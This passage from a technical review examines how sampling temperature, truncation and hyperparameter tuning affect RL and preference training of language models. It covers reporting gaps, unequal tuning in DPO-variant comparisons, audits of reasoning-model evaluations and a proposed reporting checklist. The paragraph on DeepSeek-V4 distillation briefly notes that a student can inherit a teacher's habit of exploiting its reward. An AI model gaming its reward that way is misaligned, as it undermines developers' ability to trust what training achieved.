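| *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, tasks | 1.0 | None | No KL penalty or entropy bonus |

Only the two Nemotron-Cascade reports give both a temperature and a truncation setting for a preference stage. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* has a general description that removes the KL penalty from every reinforcement learning stage, but its RLHF stage uses a KL coefficient of 0.03, so anyone following the general description would leave the penalty out of preference training.

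References to earlier work can be just as unclear. *DeepSeek-V4* describes its reinforcement learning settings as "closely aligned with our prior research", but DeepSeek-R1 alone used two temperatures. *DeepSeek-V4* and *Kimi K2.5* both report an evaluation temperature of 1.0 for their main reasoning tests. Without the training temperature, readers can't tell how much of a model's variety at 1.0 comes from the rescaling effect described earlier.

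Developers may report so little detail partly because they expect larger gains elsewhere. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek introduced no new training algorithms and attributed "essentially all of the observed gains" to better data and training environments. This supports spending effort on data, but it doesn't show that temperature has no effect, because a team that holds its optimisation procedure fixed can't measure the effect of changing it.

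DeepSeek-V4 replaces a final mixed round of reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, which also affects what the temperature is for. A single student learns to match the next-token probabilities of more than ten specialist teacher models on text that the student writes. The student can inherit a teacher's lack of variety, or a habit that the teacher learned by exploiting its reward, so the settings used to train the teachers still matter.

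Distillation also removes the need for contrast between rollouts, because the teacher's probabilities supply a target at every token and the student can learn from a single response. The GLM-5 team accordingly reduced the group size from 32 in its reasoning stage to one in its final distillation stage. At a low temperature, the student would still have a learning signal, but it would train on the teacher's predictions in a narrower range of situations.

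### Sampling rules that a temperature does not capture

Some reports describe other parts of the sampler that can matter as much as the temperature. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek addressed the truncation bias described earlier. According to *Read on DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a set of technical notes, the trainer records which tokens top-p or top-k sampling removed and excludes them when it computes the loss.

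In the earlier example where top-k sampling removes token C, the trainer would then compute probabilities over only A and B, and the update at that position would not change C's logit. This removes the bias but not the loss of exploration, since C still can't receive a reward there. Training also improves the model as sampled with truncation, and the model may behave differently if users sample without it.

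GLM-5's developers correct a related mismatch in their reasoning stage. The software that generates text and the software that trains the model can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, so the trainer ignores any token for which the two differ by more than a factor of two. If a developer applied a high temperature in only one of the two programs, this filter could remove tokens that the temperature was meant to explore. For example, if an unusual token with a single alternative has a probability of 0.1% at a temperature of 1, a sampler at 1.5 would choose it about 1% of the time. The trainer would ignore the token because of this tenfold difference, and much of the extra exploration would not contribute to training.

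Interruptions can also bias sampling. DeepSeek's computing cluster may pause a rollout at any time to free hardware for another job. Restarting unfinished responses from the beginning would favour short ones, because they are more likely to finish before the next interruption. Suppose half of a model's responses are 1,000 tokens long and half are 10,000, with a 5% risk of interruption per 1,000 tokens. If the system replaces each interrupted response with a new random one, only 39% of finished responses are long. A developer who didn't know about the problem might blame the reward model for the shorter responses. The DeepSeek-V4 team avoids this bias by saving every token as the model writes it and resuming from the same point.

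Entropy can also collapse for reasons unrelated to sampling. For each new token, GLM-5's attention selects the 2,048 most relevant earlier positions in the text. When the team used fast selection code that could give slightly different results on identical inputs, performance fell drastically within a few training steps and entropy dropped sharply. Switching to slower code that always makes the same selection for the same input solved the problem. Raising the temperature or adding an entropy bonus would not have fixed the underlying fault.

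## Are the settings reported and tuned fairly?

Papers on preference training mostly report that a new method beats an older one by a few points. Researchers can produce such a gap between equally good methods by evaluating both models at a temperature that suits only one of them, or by trying many settings for the new method and only one for the old.

### How temperature changes a comparison

In the paper that introduced DPO, the size of its lead over PPO depends on the sampling temperature. Rafailov and colleagues used each method to train GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to summarise Reddit posts. They sampled summaries at temperatures from 0 to 1 and had GPT-4 compare them with human-written ones. At temperature 0, where PPO did best, DPO won about 61% of comparisons and PPO about 57%. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's was much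 more stable.

Human raters also compared three sets of summaries with those that PPO wrote at temperature 0.

| Summaries | Win rate against PPO at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| DPO at 0.25 | 58% |
| Supervised model at 0.25 | 43% |
| PPO at 1.0 | 17% |

The last row compares one PPO model at two temperatures. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowers its Bradley-Terry score by 1.6 points, while replacing PPO with DPO raises the score by only 0.3. Someone who saw only the last two rows might conclude that PPO had made the supervised model worse. In the later summarisation comparison in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, PPO instead did worse as the temperature fell. Greedy decoding can therefore favour some PPO models and disadvantage others.

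Evaluation temperature can also change how much training appears to help. In Zhou and colleagues' ERPO experiments, which used verifiable rewards, GRPO's gain over the untrained model on MATH500 was 14 points at temperature 0.1 and 41 points at 1.0. With each model at its better temperature, the gain was 21 points. RLOO's lead over GRPO was 11 points at 0.1 but less than 2 at 1.0.

Even 21 points may overstate the gain. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured 64.3% for the same untrained model on the same benchmark, after choosing suitable sampling settings and prompts. GRPO's best score of 73.8% is only 9.5 points above that. The trained model might also score higher under their evaluation, so the true gain could be larger than 9.5 points.

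Some rankings stay the same across temperatures. In the MuSiQue test described earlier, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues found that with 30 answers, VPO beat GRPO at every temperature. With one answer, GRPO led at both ends of the range, so the ranking depended on the number of answers rather than the temperature.

The training temperature that looks best can also depend on the benchmark. In *TAROT* (2026), which trains models to write code with GRPO, a training temperature of 1.0 worked best on HumanEval and 0.7 on MBPP, another set of short programming problems. A team that tunes on one benchmark and reports results on the other could easily pick the wrong temperature.

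### Retuning preference methods

Dozens of papers propose changes to the DPO loss. To test several of them fairly, Gorbatovski et al. (*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, 2025) started eight methods from the same supervised models and searched over learning rates and $\beta$ for each. The table gives win rates at the best settings on Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and on Arena-Hard with an 8-billion-parameter one.

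| Method | Summaries | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 91.2 | 19.0 |
| IPO | 91.4 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | 91.6 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | 90.2 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | 92.6 | 17.3 |
| NCA | 91.8 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | 91.4 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | 87.2 | 13.5 |

On summaries, seven of the eight methods are within 2.4 points of each other, and each score has a standard error of more than a point. On Arena-Hard, the confidence intervals extend almost 2 points on each side, so even SimPO's lead over DPO is uncertain. The clearest difference is between the first four methods, whose losses compare the two responses in a pair, and the last four, which raise or lower the probability of each response separately. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that many advantages claimed over DPO disappear after tuning.

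Tuning mattered most for the methods that originally had no $\beta$. Adding one and tuning it raised ORPO's win rate on summaries by 7.0 points and ASFT's by 43.4. Without this step, ASFT would have looked like a failure, although most of the problem was a missing scale factor.

The search was not perfectly equal. In a further test on mathematics with Qwen2.5 models, DPO was tuned over six values of $\beta$, ORPO over 13, and SimPO over 11 as well as several margins. DPO still had the highest average on the 7-billion-parameter model, 30.2% against 28.9% for SimPO, so a larger search can't explain its lead.

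This search did not cover sampling settings. All eight methods train on fixed pairs, so the training temperature was whatever the dataset makers had used. Gorbatovski and colleagues generated text at a temperature of 0.9 with top-k truncation at 40 in their main setups, at 0 for Arena-Hard and at 1.0 for mathematics. If a method does best at 0.5, their results would therefore not show it.

PPO has a training temperature, which usually stays fixed. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model with both algorithms on five preference datasets. PPO had the higher average score on all five, by 0.1 to 1.2 points, and by 0.7 points overall. In pilot runs, the team tried three learning rates and three values of $\beta$ for DPO. For PPO, it varied the KL coefficient, the batch size and the number of passes through the data, and sampled rollouts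 at a temperature of 0.7.

PPO leads DPO by 0.7 points, but its average fell by 0.6 points when the team generated rollouts in larger batches to save time. A better training temperature might move the result by a similar amount in either direction. The experiment shows that PPO can beat DPO with these settings, but a lead this small could change with a setting that nobody varied.

### Equal settings and equal tuning

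Researchers sometimes give every method identical settings to make a comparison fair. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on grade-school mathematics, using the same code, data and learning rate for every method. Li compared plain DPO with 19 variants on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, running each with five seeds. None of the variants was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was 11.5 points worse. But at 7 billion parameters, SimPO beat every other method tested.

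The shared settings may explain part of SimPO's poor result. Li used $\beta = 0.1$ for both DPO and SimPO. In the mathematics experiments of Gorbatovski and colleagues, also on Qwen2.5 models, the best $\beta$ was 0.05 to 0.1 for DPO but 20 for SimPO, the highest value they tried. SimPO divides log-probabilities by length, so the same $\beta$ has a much weaker effect. On a 200-token answer, a $\beta$ of 0.1 multiplies the total log-probability by 0.1 in DPO but by only 0.0005 in SimPO.

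The same problem affects sampling temperature when a method adds randomness of its own. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) studies search with a model rather than preference training. One of its methods adds random noise to the model, so sampling at temperature 1.0 produces more total randomness than ordinary sampling at the same temperature. The paper therefore recommends tuning the temperature separately for each method.

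Some variants may be better than DPO, even though Li found no statistically significant improvement. The best variant, ORPO, scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, but its p-value of 0.013 missed the threshold of 0.0026 that Li set to allow for 19 comparisons. Five seeds were too few to confirm a gain of 4 points under such a strict threshold.

### Audits of reasoning models

Audits of models trained with verifiable rewards have found larger problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues list the settings used to test 21 reasoning models on AIME 2024. Eleven were tested at a temperature of 0.6, five at 0, three at 0.7 and one at 0.4, and no temperature is listed for the other one. The number of answers per problem ranged from 1 to 64.

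They then measured how much such choices matter on nine models. Changing the evaluation temperature between 0 and 1 moved accuracy by up to 15 points. Changing top-p moved it by up to 8, as did running the same model on different computing clusters. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, results from different random seeds varied by up to 15 points.

The team re-evaluated published models with ten seeds on AIME and sampling settings chosen for each model. Each group in the table begins with the model that training started from.

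| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 | 84.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant gain for the Open-RS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10–15% on several benchmarks. DeepScaleR's improvement held up on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Oat-Zero kept a large gain on MATH500 and a smaller one on AIME 2024, but almost none on AIME 2025. The advantage can also depend on the number of attempts. In a separate comparison on AIME 2024, DeepScaleR led its starting model by 9.0 points with one attempt and by 0.2 with ten.

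Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise seven popular papers, most of which reported a much lower score for the starting model than its developer or a standardised evaluation did. In several cases, the trained model scored below the properly evaluated starting model. This makes the claimed gains doubtful but doesn't prove that they are zero, because a better evaluation might raise the trained model's score too. Only testing both models in the same way can settle the question.

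These audits use finished models, so they can correct an unfair evaluation temperature but not an unfair training temperature, which would require retraining the models.

### A small audit of eight comparisons

The table is an audit of eight comparisons, most of them from earlier sections. It lists what each study tried for the baseline and for the new method, and the temperature used for evaluation. The selection is not random, so it can illustrate common practices but can't show how common they are.

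| Study | Tried for the baseline | Tried for the new method | Evaluation temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Çağatan and Akgün, entropy bonus | KL penalty at one learning rate | Six entropy coefficients, several learning rates | 0 |
| Slocum and colleagues, SPL | DPO with several temperatures and truncation rules | Eight entropy ratios | 1.0–1.5 for DPO, higher with truncation |
| Dang and colleagues, TAMPO | Three constant temperatures, one linear rise | Six versions | 1.0 |
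| Zhou and colleagues, IntroLLM | Three constant temperatures | A learned temperature from 0.6 to 1.5, and simpler versions | Each method's own rule |
| Lin and colleagues, TGRL | GRPO at two temperatures | Hot temperatures from 0.8 to 1.6 | Same decoding for all |
| Zhou and colleagues, ERPO | GRPO at its default KL weight | Several values of ERPO's coefficient | 0.1–1.5 |
| Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, VPO temperature test | One GRPO model per task | One VPO model per task | 0.7–1.5 |
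| Li, DPO variants | One setting, five seeds | One setting per variant, five seeds | 0 |

The VPO and ERPO studies both evaluated their models over a range of temperatures. The VPO study also trained one model per method, so neither method benefited from extra trials. But the ERPO study reports GRPO with a single KL weight and ERPO with several values of its coefficient, so part of ERPO's lead could come from the wider search.

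A wider search raises a method's best score even if none of its settings is better. Suppose two methods are equally good and each training run has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 12 runs scores on average 1.6 points above the true value, while a single baseline run on average matches it. Retraining the winning setting with new seeds and reporting only those results removes this bias.

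Unequal tuning can work against a paper's conclusion. Çağatan and Akgün searched more widely for an entropy bonus that would work than for a good KL penalty, and the bonus still performed worse, which makes their negative result stronger.

Lin and colleagues describe their precautions in more detail than most. They gave every method the same rollout budget, training data, rule for choosing a checkpoint and decoding settings. These controls rule out several unfair advantages, but they don't guarantee that each baseline used its best training temperature.

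Papers on offline preference training show a similar range of practices. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a small search for each method, with identical batch sizes. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) tunes the learning rate and $\beta$ for its own method, DPO and SimPO. It then tries 6 values for SimPO's margin and 11 for the new method's extra parameter, so the new method gets almost twice as many trials in the last stage.

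The number of seeds also varies widely between studies. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses one seed for all the comparisons in its sensitivity tests, and warns that its confidence intervals do not account for the choice of configuration. On its panel of 224 prompts, one new variant won 60.3% of comparisons against DPO, while the existing method $\beta$-DPO won 57.6%, a difference of six prompts.

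### Settings that nobody chose

Training libraries such as TRL, verl and OpenRLHF supply a default for any setting the user leaves blank, so a paper may omit its temperature because the researchers never set one. Defaults can change between versions, so naming the library is not enough to reproduce a run.

When a paper doesn't report its temperature, readers may also have to rely on convention. Zhou and colleagues describe 1.0 as the default training temperature in most work with verifiable rewards, while Ivison and colleagues used 0.7 for preference training with PPO. Detailed accounts of implementations can also omit sampler settings. Ivison and colleagues compare five PPO codebases on eight choices, such as reward normalisation, but not on temperature.

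*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) shows the value of documenting small choices. It reproduces OpenAI's early work on summarisation with Pythia models of several sizes and records the implementation details it needed to do so. The temperature used in the loss is also worth documenting, because a mismatch with the sampling temperature used in training can bias the updates.

A developer can test for this mismatch without reading the code. Before the first update, the trainer and the sampler use the same weights, so they should give every sampled token almost the same probability. If the sampler runs at temperature 0.7 and the trainer at 1, their log-probabilities for the earlier choice between tokens A, B and C would differ by 0.03 nats on average. A clear difference at this stage means the two use different temperatures, truncation or software.

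Li discovered that a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, was not receiving the random seed, so training runs with different seeds were identical. After fixing the fault, Li measured spreads of up to 2 points. A reported standard deviation of exactly zero across training seeds should make readers suspicious.

### Are full sweeps too expensive?

Researchers have a reasonable excuse for incomplete tuning, because it takes so much compute. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes tuning as unavoidable for preference methods and often very resource-intensive. Gorbatovski and colleagues used about 651 GPU-days for all their experiments. For Ivison and colleagues, a single PPO run took up to three days on 256 TPU chips, compared with nine hours for DPO. Training at five temperatures instead of one would multiply the compute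 for such a study by five.

Published defaults sometimes work well. After trying nine combinations for DPO, Ivison and colleagues went back to the learning rate and $\beta$ of an earlier recipe. The training temperature also made little difference in the judge-training experiments described earlier.

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) tested most directly whether default settings suffice. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, across a grid of learning rates and $\beta$ values. They scored the models partly with Elo, a rating scale on which a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning a comparison. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart, while the gain from DPO over the supervised model was 176. The worst settings left the model below its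 starting point.

A default would probably not be the worst setting on the grid, so 295 points overstates the usual loss from not tuning. But good settings did not transfer reliably to other training data or model sizes, even neighbouring ones. Gorbatovski and colleagues also found that the best $\beta$ for DPO varied between models, from 0.003 on one Llama model to 0.1 on one of the Qwen models. A default is a sensible starting point for the model and data it came from, but using it elsewhere is a guess.

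The choice of score used to select settings also matters. Mahadik and colleagues found that validation loss, which takes almost no compute to measure, was a poor guide to benchmark performance. On average, the setting with the lowest loss was about halfway between the best and worst settings on the benchmarks. Chat benchmarks gave fairly similar results to each other, but on the 4-billion-parameter model their results were best at a learning rate of $4 \times 10^{-7}$, while results on tests of knowledge and reasoning were best at $2 \times 10^{-6}$. A paper should therefore report which score was used to select its settings.

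They also found that runs only 20–30% complete were already useful for ranking the settings, so a search can use less compute. If a team runs 12 settings for a quarter of the training and continues only the best two, it uses the compute of 4.5 full runs instead of 12.

This shortcut is limited when tuning the training temperature. The first comparison in *Scaling Up RL* showed that a hotter run can start with a lower training reward and still overtake a cooler one. Short runs should therefore be compared at a common evaluation temperature, not by training reward. Mahadik and colleagues varied only the learning rate and $\beta$, so it is still uncertain how well early rankings work for temperature.

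Limited compute is a poor reason to leave temperature out of a search altogether. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, reports sweeps over the learning rate, the KL coefficient and the batch size for offline and online DPO. A team with enough compute for such sweeps could replace a few of the trials with runs at another training temperature. Varying the evaluation temperature takes even less compute because it requires no training.

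### What to report

A paper could answer most of the questions above with a short appendix table. The entries here are invented and describe a GRPO run with a learned reward model.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Training temperature and truncation | 0.9, none |
| Loss temperature | 0.9 |
| Schedule | Constant |
| Entropy per token at the training temperature | 0.31 nats at the start, 0.22 at the end |
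| Entropy bonus, KL coefficient, clipping band | 0, 0.02, 0.8–1.2 |
| Rollouts and selection | 8 per prompt, all used |
| Evaluation temperature and truncation | 0 to 1.2, none; main result at 0.7 |
| Search for each method | 12 trials; three temperatures, four learning rates |
| Score used to choose settings | Win rate on 500 validation prompts |
| Seeds | 3 training seeds for the final setting |
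| Software | Library version and full configuration file |

For DPO, the first row should describe how the training pairs were generated, including which model wrote them. If the dataset's makers did not record the temperature, the table should list it as unrecorded.

With these entries, readers can correct for effects that a single score doesn't show. In the invented run, the training temperature is 0.9 but the main result uses 0.7, so a reader can tell that some of the model's apparent certainty comes from the rescaling effect described earlier.

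### A cheap fair comparison

Suppose a team wants to know whether an entropy bonus improves GRPO with a learned reward model. A full grid of three temperatures and four learning rates takes 12 runs for plain GRPO. Testing three bonus weights at each of these settings takes 36 runs for the new method, so the comparison needs 48 runs even with one seed per setting. The following plan takes the equivalent of 15 runs and treats the two methods equally.

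1. **Match the starting entropy.** The team samples from the starting model at several temperatures and finds those that give about 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 nats per token. For the AceReason model described earlier, these would be about 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. Both methods use the same three values. If one method changes the temperature during a response, the team adjusts its schedule until the average entropy matches.
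2. **Give each method 12 trials.** Plain GRPO uses its full grid. The new method uses 12 random combinations from its larger grid. Each trial runs for a quarter of the training, which costs three full runs per method.
3. **Finish the best two.** The team picks them by win rate on validation prompts, with a judge that did not supply the training reward. Completing them costs another 1.5 runs per method, after which the same judge selects one.
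4. **Retrain the winner with three new seeds.** This costs three runs per method. Only these runs count in the final comparison, which removes the advantage of having picked the luckiest trial.
5. **Evaluate over a range of temperatures.** The team tests every final model at 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, and at its own training temperature. It plots quality and diversity at each one on prompts that played no part in the selection.

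Three seeds give only moderate precision. If each method's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds, the difference between two methods' averages has a standard error of about 0.8 points. That is precise enough to detect a gain of 3 points but not one of half a point.

The curves from the last step also show whether changing the evaluation temperature could produce the same gain. If the bonus merely rescales the model's probabilities, plain GRPO at a higher evaluation temperature should reach nearly the same combination of quality and diversity. If the new method has better quality at the same diversity, changing the evaluation temperature can't produce the same gain. If the quality curves cross, each method is better over part of the range, and the paper should report where they cross instead of calling one method better overall.
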